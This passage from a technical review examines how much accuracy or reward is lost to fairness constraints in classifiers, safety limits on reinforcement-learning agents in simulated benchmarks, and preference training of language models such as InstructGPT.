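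Being able to set a separate cut-off for each group also mattered. Rodolfa and colleagues tried a method that builds the fairness constraint into training. It equalises recall at the model's own cut-off, but a programme with 500 places has to use a different one, where the guarantee no longer holds. Recall on the resulting list was no more equal across groups than on a list from an ordinary model. Ghani reports in *Do we have to sacrifice accuracy in order to be fair?* that the team also tried removing the protected attribute and resampling the training data, but only adjusting the scores afterwards consistently improved fairness. Cruz and Hardt later reached a similar view of postprocessing from a much larger comparison. Ghani also warned that "off-the-shelf systems won't work" (quoted in Aupperlee, 2021, *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*).

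### Detaining defendants in Broward County

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied the decision to detain or release defendants before trial. They used records of 3,377 black and white defendants from Broward County, Florida, the county in the COMPAS dispute. They trained a model without race as an input to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS did.

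The researchers compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. The unconstrained rule detained the 30% with the highest predicted risk, and the others each used the best cut-offs that satisfied a fairness definition. They averaged the results over 100 random train-test splits of the data.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees the unconstrained rule would release |
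|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates (demographic parity) | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false-positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among defendants with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

The last column shows another loss, which falls on defendants. Under demographic parity, about one detainee in six is in jail only because of the constraint. The unconstrained rule, however, detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who were not later arrested for a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

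### Why the two studies differ

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also fixed the number of places and allowed group cut-offs, so those two features can't by themselves make fairness nearly free.

The units explain part of the contrast. Suppose that 170 of every 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and that the unconstrained rule detains 300 defendants, including 100 of those 170. The other 70 offend after release. A 9% increase means 6.3 more crimes and 6.3 fewer correct detentions, which lowers precision from 33.3% to 31.2%. That is about three times the loss in the invented outreach programme. But on the Broward measure, the outreach programme's 3.4 extra missed cases would be added to the 2,000 it already missed, an increase of 0.2%, and the Broward loss would be about fifty times as large. Both comparisons are valid, but comparing 9% directly with "under one point" mixes the two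 measures.

The definitions of fairness also differ. Unlike demographic parity, equal recall allows a programme to select more people from a group with more need. The comparison within Broward County shows the effect of the definition more clearly, because the data, model and number of detainees stay the same. Counting prior convictions as a legitimate reason for different treatment more than halves the estimated increase in crime. If every input counted as legitimate, the constraint would have no effect.

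The loss of accuracy also depends on how risk is distributed. In the Broward data, more black defendants had high predicted risk, partly because more of them had prior arrests. Equalising detention at 30% means detaining 12 more of every 100 white defendants, including some whose risk is well below the original cut-off. The swaps therefore involve people with quite different predicted risks, as in the severe case of the bank with two very different groups of applicants. Even when Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, a single cut-off detained more people from the group with the wider spread.

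Neither study applied the other's definition to its own data, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the definitions and how much from the populations.

### Lending without group cut-offs

American lenders also may not base lending decisions on protected characteristics such as race, which makes separate cut-offs for each group legally risky. They can instead look for a model that performs about as well with less disparity. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people in and around the industry, found that some firms build thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. Upturn, the non-profit that co-wrote the study, says practice varies widely between firms. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists other tolerances in use, such as accepting any model within the confidence interval of the current one's performance,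 or any model that still beats the firm's previous system. Firms that use such rules decide how much performance they are willing to lose before they know how much they will lose.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* derives how good a lender's model must be before equal approval rates necessarily make it worse. It scores a model by the share of repayers it approves minus a weight times the share of defaulters it approves. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each group, 60 in group A and 45 in group B would repay, and the weight is 1. A perfect model approves all the repayers and no defaulters, and the best way to equalise its approval rates is to reject 15 repayers in group A. It then approves 90 of the 105 repayers and scores 0.86. Any model that scores less than this has an alternative with equal approval rates and a score at least as high. This includes a model that approves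 80% of repayers and 25% of defaulters, which scores 0.55.

The proof refutes the argument that a trade-off between accuracy and fairness is mathematically unavoidable for ordinary models. It doesn't give the lender a better model, because it covers every possible set of decisions, including ones that nobody could make without knowing who will repay.

In the same paper, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas tested how far a lender could reduce disparity in practice. They retrained models on random resamples of the data, chose the least disparate of 100 and tested it on fresh data. On Adult, a dataset for predicting whether people earn more than $50,000, the search narrowed the gap in selection rates by 1.0 point for random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees) and raised their score by 1.2 points. For logistic regression, the gap narrowed by 1.7 points but the score fell by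 1.9. On German Credit, a much smaller dataset with a small initial gap, they found no significant improvement.

Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) did this on a larger scale in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, training about four million models on income, employment and mortgage data. Among models of the same type trained on the same dataset, disparity often varied by about 20%, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. A developer could therefore usually choose a low-disparity model with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was random forests on mortgage data, where choosing the least disparate model might lower accuracy by about 5%. After about 60 models, each additional one reduced disparity by only hundredths of a percent.

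These figures probably overstate what a large lender would find. Each model learned from a sample of at most 3,000 records, while lenders may have hundreds of thousands or millions. Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to be more alike when they learn from more data, so choosing among them would remove less disparity.

Two equally accurate models may also differ in profit. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) considers a lender that loses the loan amount L when a borrower defaults and earns interest R when the borrower repays. The lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is at least L/(L + R), which is 80% for a loan of $100 with $25 interest. Approving ten more defaulters and ten more repayers leaves the number of errors unchanged but costs the lender $750. For this reason, the paper requires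 an alternative model to do no worse on either kind of error, approving defaulters or rejecting repayers.

Their method searches all linear models for the one with the least disparity within those limits, so it can also prove that no better linear model exists. They found less discriminatory alternatives in several consumer-finance tasks, even under this stricter test. They also reject models that randomise decisions, because a refused applicant could reapply until approved.

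All of these searches require data on who would repay, but lenders see repayment only for the people they approve. Lenders therefore don't know a model's accuracy on rejected applicants or how much accuracy they would give up by approving some of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) develops a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, in a framework meant for data with this gap.

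### Testing a hospital's algorithm

A deployed model may be far enough from the fairness-accuracy frontier that it can be made both fairer and more accurate. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to automatically enrol the 3% of patients with the highest risk scores in a care programme. The data covered 43,202 white and 5,582 Black patients.

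The study measured accuracy separately for each group, as the average number of active chronic illnesses that enrolled patients had the following year. Disparity was the difference between the two averages. The researchers trained a new model on half the data, compared it with the hospital's on the other half, and repeated this seven times so that the result wouldn't depend on a single split. In the first split, the average rose from 6.3 to 7.4 illnesses for enrolled Black patients and from 5.1 to 7.4 for enrolled white patients. The new model therefore selected sicker patients in both groups and almost eliminated the disparity. The statistical test supported a 64% reduction in disparity with no loss of accuracy for either group.

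The hospital's algorithm predicted spending on patients rather than illness. When Auerbach and colleagues redefined accuracy as the medical spending of the people enrolled, they could no longer establish that an improvement was possible. This doesn't prove the algorithm was the best available for that purpose, because the data may have been too limited or the search too weak. But it shows how much the trade-off between fairness and accuracy depends on the objective. Fairness came with a gain in accuracy when the goal was to find the sickest patients, because the existing model was optimised to predict spending, but there may be a real trade-off if the hospital wants to find the most expensive patients.

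### Comparisons of many methods

Recent comparisons also find that how much accuracy a fairness method appears to lose depends on what it is compared with. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) covers image models and models that handle both images and text. Well-tuned ordinary training often matched or beat specialised fairness methods. Randomly altering the training images, a standard way to improve accuracy, also improved fairness on several datasets. Methods that penalise disparity during training had pronounced trade-offs. The benchmark used different criteria to select the best ordinary models and the best fairness models, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

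An average can also hide who bears a loss. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examined bias-mitigation methods on tabular data, the kind used in lending and hiring. Depending on the method, selection rates rose substantially for the disadvantaged group in 38–84% of tasks and fell substantially for the advantaged group in 31–63%. Earlier work on images and text had instead found that methods often narrowed gaps by making performance worse for both groups. When the number of places is fixed, as in the public programmes, every place that one group gains is a place that another loses, even if precision stays the same.

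### Biased labels

All of these measurements treat the recorded outcomes as correct. Suppose that 40 of 100 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit an offence, but police patrol one more heavily and arrest all 40 offenders there and only 30 in the other. A model that flags exactly the people arrested has perfect recorded accuracy and a 10-point gap between the rates at which it flags people in the two neighbourhoods. A model that flags all the offenders has no gap, but its recorded accuracy is 95% because the ten offenders who weren't arrested are counted as errors. The second model therefore appears 5 points less accurate than the first, although it is actually 5 points more accurate.

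Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea in simulations where they controlled the amount and type of bias. They trained models on biased data and evaluated them against both the biased and the unbiased labels. The trade-off between fairness and accuracy appeared only with the biased labels, and with the unbiased labels the two sometimes improved together. They also found that applying a fairness requirement to additional unlabeled data could improve both fairness and accuracy.

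Dutta and colleagues (2020) made the argument theoretically in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*. They proved that one can always construct ideal data distributions on which a fair classifier is also the most accurate, even if it loses accuracy on the data actually collected. They add that the trade-off can also arise because the available inputs distinguish the outcomes less well in one group than in another. In that case, collecting more informative data about the first group can reduce the loss of accuracy.

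Unbiased labels are rarely available. Wick and colleagues had them because they generated the data, and an ideal distribution can exist without matching the real world. There is no record of everyone in Broward County who committed a violent crime without being arrested. If police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the estimated 9% increase in crime is too high, but we can't tell from the arrest records by how much. Correcting the labels won't always remove the trade-off either, because demographic parity still conflicts with perfect accuracy when the groups' true rates differ. The hospital study is more persuasive than the simulations on this point, because Auerbach and colleagues had a second recorded outcome that was closer to what the programme was for.

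Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, criticise this literature for assuming that accuracy and fairness are inherently opposed, that mathematical equality adequately models fairness, and that researchers can measure both without considering the history behind the data. They also criticise the assumption that collecting more data about marginalised people is a reasonable remedy, which would apply to the suggestion from Dutta and colleagues. People who have already been heavily surveilled may have good reasons to object to more surveillance. Cooper and Abrams argue that leaving these assumptions unexamined can introduce new unfairness into work intended to reduce it.

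They question the choice of objective, not the mathematics of constraints, and the hospital and arrest examples both suggest they are right to do so. A precise estimate of lost accuracy is of little use if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of what anyone wanted to predict. The word "accuracy" also gives that outcome an authority it may not deserve. But an agency with limited places still has to decide whom to help, and the loss would remain even if no one estimated it.

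### When fairness was cheap

Fairness constraints reduced accuracy least where they reassigned places among people with similar chances of the outcome. In the public programmes, the organisations selected relatively few cases, could set a different cut-off for each group, and needed to equalise recall rather than selection rates. The constraints also reduced accuracy little, or even improved it, where the existing model had room to improve, either because its developers had trained it to predict the wrong thing or because they had never looked for a fairer model of similar accuracy.

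Accuracy losses were larger in Broward County, where predicted risk differed considerably between the groups and equal detention rates required decisions far from the original cut-off. Losses in lending were in between. Searching across models often reduced disparity with little or no loss of accuracy, but seldom removed it entirely, and most of the public evidence comes from datasets far smaller than a large lender's. A lender that has already searched thousands of models has probably found the reductions in disparity that don't lower accuracy, so further reductions would likely make its predictions less accurate.

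## What does a safety limit cost a reinforcement-learning agent?

Unlike a classifier, which decides each case separately, a reinforcement-learning agent makes a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the situations it meets next. A robot that cuts across a danger zone, for example, reaches its goal sooner and has time to reach more. How much reward an agent loses under a safety limit depends on whether there is a safe way to earn nearly as much, and whether the training algorithm finds it. In simulated tasks, agents have kept anything from nearly all of their reward to almost none, sometimes on the same task with the same limit.

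### Constrained Markov decision processes

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the agent in state s chooses an action a, earns a reward r(s, a), incurs a penalty c(s, a) if the action is unsafe, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. The sum of penalties over an episode is the violation total, which most papers in this field call "cost". The goal is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the largest expected sum of rewards among policies whose expected violation total is at most a limit d. Many versions also discount later steps, multiplying rewards and penalties at step t by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1.

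*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, limits a robot's average violation total to 25 per episode. In one task, Point Goal, a small robot earns reward by reaching goals and adds to its violation total by entering hazards on the way. Because the limit applies to the average, a robot with a total of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half meets it.

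### Why the ideal frontier has no dents

A policy determines how often the agent does each thing. Write μ(s, a) for the expected number of times it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

expected reward = Σ μ(s, a) r(s, a), and expected violation total = Σ μ(s, a) c(s, a).

These visit frequencies have to balance, because an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. For every state s′,

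Σₐ μ(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) μ(s, a),

where start(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, P is the probability of moving there, and the last sum covers all states and actions. Conversely, any non-negative numbers that balance belong to some policy, which chooses each action in a state in proportion to its μ. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing μ. The reward, the violation total and the balance conditions are all straight-line functions of μ, so with finitely many states and actions this is a linear programme.

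If we average the best visit frequencies at two different limits, the averages still balance, so some policy produces them. That policy's violation total is at most midway between the limits, and its reward is midway between the two best rewards. The frontier at the midpoint is therefore at least as high as the straight line between the two points. This holds for any two limits, so the frontier is concave, and a weighted sum of reward and violations, with a penalty weight λ, can trace it.

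Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route, with a reward of 10 and a violation total of 50, or a long one, with a reward of 6 and no violations. If the average violation total is limited to 25, the best policy takes each route half the time and earns an average reward of 8. The shadow price is 4/50, or 0.08. When violations are penalized at that weight, the two routes score the same, so the weight alone doesn't determine how often the robot should take each.

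Trained agents may not reach this frontier. Averaging the weights of two neural networks does not average their behaviour, so the boundary of the outcomes available to networks of a given size can curve inward in places. Training may also stop far from the best policy the network could represent, especially if the agent never tried the behaviour that would have worked.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

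The most common way to impose the limit is the Lagrangian method. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, another robot benchmark, describe it as alternating between two updates:

1. With λ fixed, improve the policy on reward minus λ times the violation total.
2. With the policy fixed, measure its violation total C and change λ by a small step size times C − d, without letting it go below zero.

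The developer chooses the limit, and training searches for the penalty. The second update raises the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lowers it when the agent is below the limit.

In the delivery example, suppose λ starts at zero with a step size of 0.001. The robot takes the short route and exceeds the limit by 25, so λ rises by 0.025 per update until it reaches 0.1, where the long route becomes better. The robot is then 25 below the limit, so λ falls back to 0.075 and the short route becomes better again. The average over many updates is right, with a reward of 8 and a violation total of 25, but when training stops, the robot has a total of either 0 or 50.

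Real policies change more gradually, so λ keeps rising past the necessary level while the agent is still learning to avoid a hazard. The agent then becomes overcautious and stays that way until λ falls again. A PID controller, a standard engineering device, reduces these swings by adding two terms to the running sum of past excesses. One depends on the current excess and falls to zero when the excess does, and the other depends on how fast violations are changing.

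*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) compared the two versions on six tasks built on the video game Doom, where the agent sees only the screen. The paper used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that here ignores penalties, as a reference and treated its reward as an upper bound. The table gives results for three of the tasks at the easiest of three difficulty levels, with violation totals in brackets.

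| Task | PPO, no limit | Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precipice Plunge: climb down a cave without falling far | 243.4 (475.6) | 147.2 (45.0) | 231.5 (43.9) |
| Armament Burden: carry weapons without overloading | 9.7 (109.3) | 7.5 (52.4) | 9.0 (49.8) |
| Collateral Damage: hit moving targets, spare bystanders | 78.6 (41.1) | 29.1 (5.6) | 43.3 (5.0) |

In Precipice Plunge, the Lagrangian and PID agents both cut violations by about 91%, but the Lagrangian agent earned only 60% of PPO's reward, while the PID agent earned 95%. The PID agent also earned more reward than the Lagrangian agent on each of the other five tasks, with a slightly lower violation total.

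### Drawing the curve

Each entry in that table comes from a single limit, so it can't show whether a slightly looser limit would have recovered most of the loss. For HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues also trained the Lagrangian agent with a higher and a lower limit. Stricter limits gave lower rewards, and in some tasks the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit. For CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues used limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by substantially more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it, as one would expect from a concave frontier.

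HASARD also includes a sweep that keeps the penalty weight fixed throughout training. The rewards in this sweep do not match those in the benchmark's main results, so they are comparable only with each other. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and must avoid harmful ones.

| Penalty weight | Remedy Rush: reward | Violation total | Collateral Damage: reward | Violation total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
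| 0.1 | 94.9 | 50.5 | 109.6 | 41.3 |
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 23.1 | 86.7 | 33.2 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 64.8 | 24.6 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 8.6 |

In Remedy Rush, removing one unit of violation lowers reward by 1.4 points between the first two rows, and the loss rises to 2.3 and then 3.1 points over the next two steps. In Collateral Damage the loss per unit falls from 2.8 to 2.5 to 2.1 points, which cannot happen on an ideal frontier. Choosing at random between the first and last agents, with odds that make the average violation total 24.6, would give an average reward of about 69. The agent trained with a weight of 1 earns 64.8 at that total. Unless the difference is noise, that agent is below the frontier.

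Retraining an agent for every point on a curve takes a lot of compute. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by training one model on recorded episodes, with the desired reward and violation total as inputs that a user can change after training. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) found that such agents exceeded the requested violation total on some tasks and stayed needlessly far below it on others. A curve drawn from these agents should therefore use the violation totals they produce rather than the totals requested.

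Many papers report only whether an agent met one fixed limit. CRAX's summary table, for example, counts how often each algorithm kept its total below 25 and how often it had the highest reward among those that did. The Lagrangian agent passed 23 of 24 tests but had the highest reward in only two. It failed the other test with a total of 25.3. In one test it passed, where a six-legged robot must keep four of its feet off the ground, it had a total of 1.4 and a reward of zero.

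Dividing an agent's violations by those of an unconstrained agent can also mislead, because the ratio can fall when the unconstrained agent's violations rise. When Zhao and colleagues replaced stationary hazards with ones that chase the robot, this ratio fell for most algorithms while reward stayed about the same. But the unconstrained agent's violations had risen, so the algorithms did not necessarily commit fewer violations than before.

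### When the rewarding route runs through the hazard

A limit reduces reward only slightly when a safe route leads to nearly the same place. At the easiest level of Precipice Plunge, the cave has a staircase with 24-unit steps, and falls of up to 96 units do no damage. An agent trained with a fixed penalty reached a reward of 237.7, compared with 243.4 for PPO, and had a violation total of 0.7. The Lagrangian agent's loss of 96 points was therefore almost entirely avoidable.

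At the hardest level, the rows of pillars are 192 units apart and the pillars move up and down. The agent earns 0.05 per unit of depth and takes 0.1 damage for each unit fallen beyond 96, so dropping one row typically adds 9.6 to both the reward and the violation total. The PID agent finished close to this one-to-one ratio, with a reward of 54.0 and a total of 49.6, while PPO reached 487. A human player earned 104.6 with a total of only 21.5, so there are less damaging ways down, perhaps by waiting for a pillar to rise.

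CRAX shows a similar contrast between the small robot in Point Goal at the easiest level and a two-link arm with a fixed base. The arm has to reach a target among ten hazards without any part of it overlapping a hazard.

| Algorithm | Point Goal, level 1 | Reacher Reach, level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 36.6 (100.4) | 206.2 (105.6) |
| CRPO | 33.2 (24.8) | 140.0 (25.0) |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 (25.1) | 125.4 (24.2) |
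| PID | 34.0 (24.9) | 42.7 (23.6) |
| Lagrangian | 34.3 (24.9) | 18.5 (23.1) |

CRPO has no penalty weight and instead takes a step to improve reward when the agent is within the limit, or to reduce violations when it isn't. FOCOPS enforces the limit while restricting how far each update can change the policy. On Point Goal, all four constrained agents removed about three quarters of the violations and lost at most 9% of the reward. In one recorded episode, the CRPO robot went around most hazards and still reached 31 goals, compared with 33 for PPO. With the arm, which has far fewer ways around an obstacle, even the best constrained agent lost about a third of its reward.

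Liu and colleagues check for this conflict in recorded data by comparing the highest reward among episodes within the limit with the highest among episodes at or beyond it. If the best episode is within the limit, training that only maximises reward may be enough, and in their experiments it often produced safe agents on such data. If the best episode is at or beyond the limit, the difference between the two rewards is the reward lost to the constraint within that dataset. The comparison is less reliable in tasks with a lot of chance, because one lucky episode can combine a high reward with few violations.

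### The same limit with different algorithms

On the arm task, the four constrained agents had almost the same total violations at the end, but their rewards ranged from 9% to 68% of PPO's. A paper that tested only the Lagrangian agent would report that the limit removes 91% of PPO's reward. CRPO kept 68% under the same limit, so the limit itself accounts for a loss of at most 32%.

In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) found a similar spread on a task in which a robot earns reward for circling but must stay within a boundary. They compared their own algorithm, SafeQIL, with three others. Each algorithm had to infer the constraint from 40 human demonstrations. SAC, the unconstrained baseline, earned a reward of 58.8 with a violation total of 392.

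| Algorithm | Reward | Share of baseline reward | Reduction in violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeQIL | 27.1 ± 4.1 | 46% | 92% |
| VICRL | 26.3 ± 0.7 | 45% | 99% |
| SAC-GAIL | 11.9 ± 9.6 | 20% | 91% |
| ICRL | 8.2 ± 17.1 | 14% | 91% |

The results come from only three training runs per algorithm, and the standard deviations are wide, so the ranking of the last two is unreliable. Some of the lost reward may also come from inferring the constraint incorrectly. Still, VICRL removed more violations than SAC-GAIL and ICRL while keeping more than twice the reward, which is hard to explain if the limit itself reduces reward by a fixed amount.

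Training settings matter as much as the choice of algorithm. PPO has a setting that restricts how much each update can change the policy. In CRAX's task of pushing a block to a goal, tightening this setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the Lagrangian agent's reward from 25 to 81, while its violation total stayed near 25. Unconstrained PPO earned 64.5 with the looser setting. Compared with that score, the safety limit appears to cut reward by more than half at 0.3 and raise it by a quarter at 0.1, although the setting has nothing to do with safety. CRAX did not test the tighter setting on unconstrained PPO, which might also have improved.

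A limit that does not bind provides another check. On the easiest level of a task where a humanoid robot walks under a low ceiling, PPO earned a reward of 5,230 with a violation total of 20, already below the limit of 25, while the Lagrangian agent earned 2,793. The Lagrangian agent's average violation total never exceeded the limit during training, so there was little to push its penalty weight above zero. Most of the difference in reward probably reflects variation between runs or software details, and none of it is reward that the limit required the agent to give up.

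PPO's reward is not a reliable upper bound either. At the second level of Armament Burden, PPO earned 4.2, while an agent trained with a fixed penalty earned 7.6 with far fewer violations. Overloading slows the agent down, so avoiding it also helps with the task. At the first level, a human player earned 18.6, nearly twice PPO's reward, and had a violation total of 42.8. The human had more actions available, but Tomilin and colleagues found that giving the Lagrangian agent the same actions lowered its reward.

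### Limits close to zero

Penalties are never negative, so an agent can meet a limit of zero on their expected total only by avoiding every action that might cause a violation. If every useful action carries a small risk, the agent can do nothing useful. A slightly looser limit may restore much of the reward.

A zero limit also breaks the Lagrangian update. The agent can never be below the limit, so λ can rise but never fall, and the penalty added by early violations is permanent. This may help explain the results in GUARD, where every constrained algorithm had a limit of zero. Lagrangian agents reduced violations the most of the three families tested, but they didn't eliminate them, and they lost much of their reward on complex robots.

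HASARD includes a zero-limit version in which a violation ends the episode or erases the agent's progress. The Lagrangian agent earned almost no reward on five of the six tasks because it learned to stand still. It did well only in Precipice Plunge, where it could take the stairs. The harsher rules account for some of the loss, since they also make it harder to learn from mistakes.

Human demonstrations suggest that an agent could avoid all violations without giving up so much reward. The demonstrator in the SafeQIL experiments committed no violations on any of the four tasks. On three of them, the demonstrator earned between 41% and 72% of the unconstrained agent's reward. On the fourth, which involved pushing an object with a simulated car, the demonstrator earned about five times the unconstrained agent's reward.

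### Safety while the agent is learning

A final violation total leaves out what the agent did during training, which matters little in a simulator but a great deal for a physical robot. As Wachi and colleagues explain, algorithms that learn by interacting with their environment usually don't guarantee safety until they have finished learning. Those that guarantee safety during learning tend to need strong assumptions, such as knowing in advance how actions change the state, and can be too cautious to perform well.

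P3O increases its penalty step by step while the agent exceeds the limit. In CRAX, it learned faster than both the Lagrangian and PID agents on five of eight tasks, but it also had the most violations during training on seven of the eight. On a task where a humanoid must keep below a speed limit, P3O's average excess over all of training was larger than the limit itself, although the finished agent complied. Requiring the agent to stay within the limit throughout training would have ruled out some of the experience it learned from.

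Starting with easier tasks can recover some of the reward an agent loses by exploring cautiously. For HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues trained one PID agent for 300 million steps on the hardest level of Remedy Rush, and another for 100 million steps on each level in turn. The first agent earned a reward of 6.7 and the second earned 18.8. Both ended with violation totals of 5 or less.

Learning from recorded data avoids new violations during training but makes the limit harder to enforce afterwards. Liu and colleagues point out that if an algorithm overestimates every policy's reward by the same amount, it still picks the right policy. The same error in the violation total matters, because the algorithm compares that total with a fixed limit. If the estimate is slightly too low, the agent will exceed the limit. An estimate that is too high will make the agent give up reward to stay further below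 the limit than it needs to.

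## What does training on human preferences cost in other abilities?

PPO, the algorithm that served as the unconstrained baseline for simulated robots, is also a standard way to train chatbots on human preferences. In chatbots it involves two trade-offs that are easy to confuse. Preference training can damage skills the language model already had, such as translation, and the usual limit on KL divergence reduces the reward the model can earn. In the best-known early experiment, tightening the KL limit protected the older skills poorly.

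### What InstructGPT lost

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on contractors' demonstrations and then applied RLHF, using PPO and the contractors' rankings of answers. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully chosen prompt. But PPO on its own lowered scores on several public tests. The table shows results for the largest models, with a few worked examples in each prompt.

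| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. While PPO raised the reward, the researchers also kept training the model to predict the kind of text GPT-3 had originally learned from. The full objective was

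reward − β × KL divergence + γ × log-probability of pretraining text,

with γ set to 27.8. This recovered the whole loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on DROP and translation, and contractors liked the answers about as much as before. It also doubled the training time. The recovery was weaker on DROP when the prompt contained no worked examples. There the score had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1, and the pretraining text brought it back only to 15.2.

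Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler remedy of a stronger KL penalty. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised β to 100 times its usual value and measured divergence from the original GPT-3. The reward dropped significantly, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover. This is probably because the penalty applies only to the prompts used in preference training, so a model can stay close to GPT-3 on customers' instructions and still change its behaviour on reading tests absent from training.

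These tests cover a small part of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of their requests, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. A customer who wants email drafts may never notice a 20-point drop on SQuADv2.

### Losses in small models, gains in large ones

Anthropic soon reported a more favourable result. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and averaged their scores on seven language tests. These are the models from Canale's review whose scores fell at small sizes and rose at 13 and 52 billion parameters, though the rise appeared only when the prompts had no worked examples. The large models improved on every test except TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

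The small models may have been at an unfair disadvantage. Nearly all the human comparisons were of text written by 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model that scored the small models was trained on little writing like theirs.

The gains measured in large models also depend at least partly on how the baseline model is prompted. Most of the advantage of preference training disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, which show a model without that training how to answer the test. Preference training also improved large code models' scores on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, although the human feedback contained hardly any code. But when Bai and colleagues put a couple of code examples in the original model's prompt, it did slightly better than the preference-trained one.

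### Averaging the weights before and after training

Both of those studies compare a few finished models. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, plotted scores on other skills across a range of reward levels. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations. Then they repeatedly sampled several answers to each prompt and trained the model on the one with the highest reward. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation from French fell steadily. Scores on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell.

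They then compared ways of limiting the damage, including stopping early, penalising changes to the weights and training only a small set of added weights. Each one preserved more of the old skills but gave up reward. The best frontier came from a very simple method, which is to average the model's weights from before and after preference training:

new weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after.

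Varying α from 0 to 1 gives a curve from a single training run. Averaging also beat mixing in old training text on two of three groups of tests, even when the researchers used four times as much old text as preference data. That old text was only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, which may be too little to refresh every skill. Lin and colleagues recommend an α of 0.2, which by their formula gives the preference-trained weights only a fifth of the weight in the average.

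They think this happens because the two sets of weights rely on partly different features of the text, and an average can use both. Averaging should help most in the layers nearest the input, where different tasks need similar features, such as good representations of words. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, reward and the older skills both improved. They therefore developed a version that divides the layers into three blocks and picks a separate α for each, keeping the mean α fixed and choosing the combination with the highest reward. The table shows its effect on two public chatbots of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging how often their answers beat a reference system's.

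| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1% | 37.5 | 66.3 | 36.6 |
| With averaging | 9.3% | 38.9 | 66.6 | 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.2 | 66.3 | 38.1 |
| With averaging | 11.5% | 42.5 | 66.4 | 38.7 |

Every score rose, so if the differences are real, the original chatbots were below the frontier and some of their alignment tax was avoidable. But the changes in win rate are small enough to be chance, since a win rate near 10% on about 800 prompts has a standard error of roughly one point. It is safer to conclude that averaging recovered a little reading and translation ability with no visible drop in win rate.

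### Forgetting in newer models

Most developers now start from a model that has already had preference training and adapt it further. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) further trained seven such Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They measured the changes with 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, default behaviour and the ability to follow formats and use tools. They compared instruction tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

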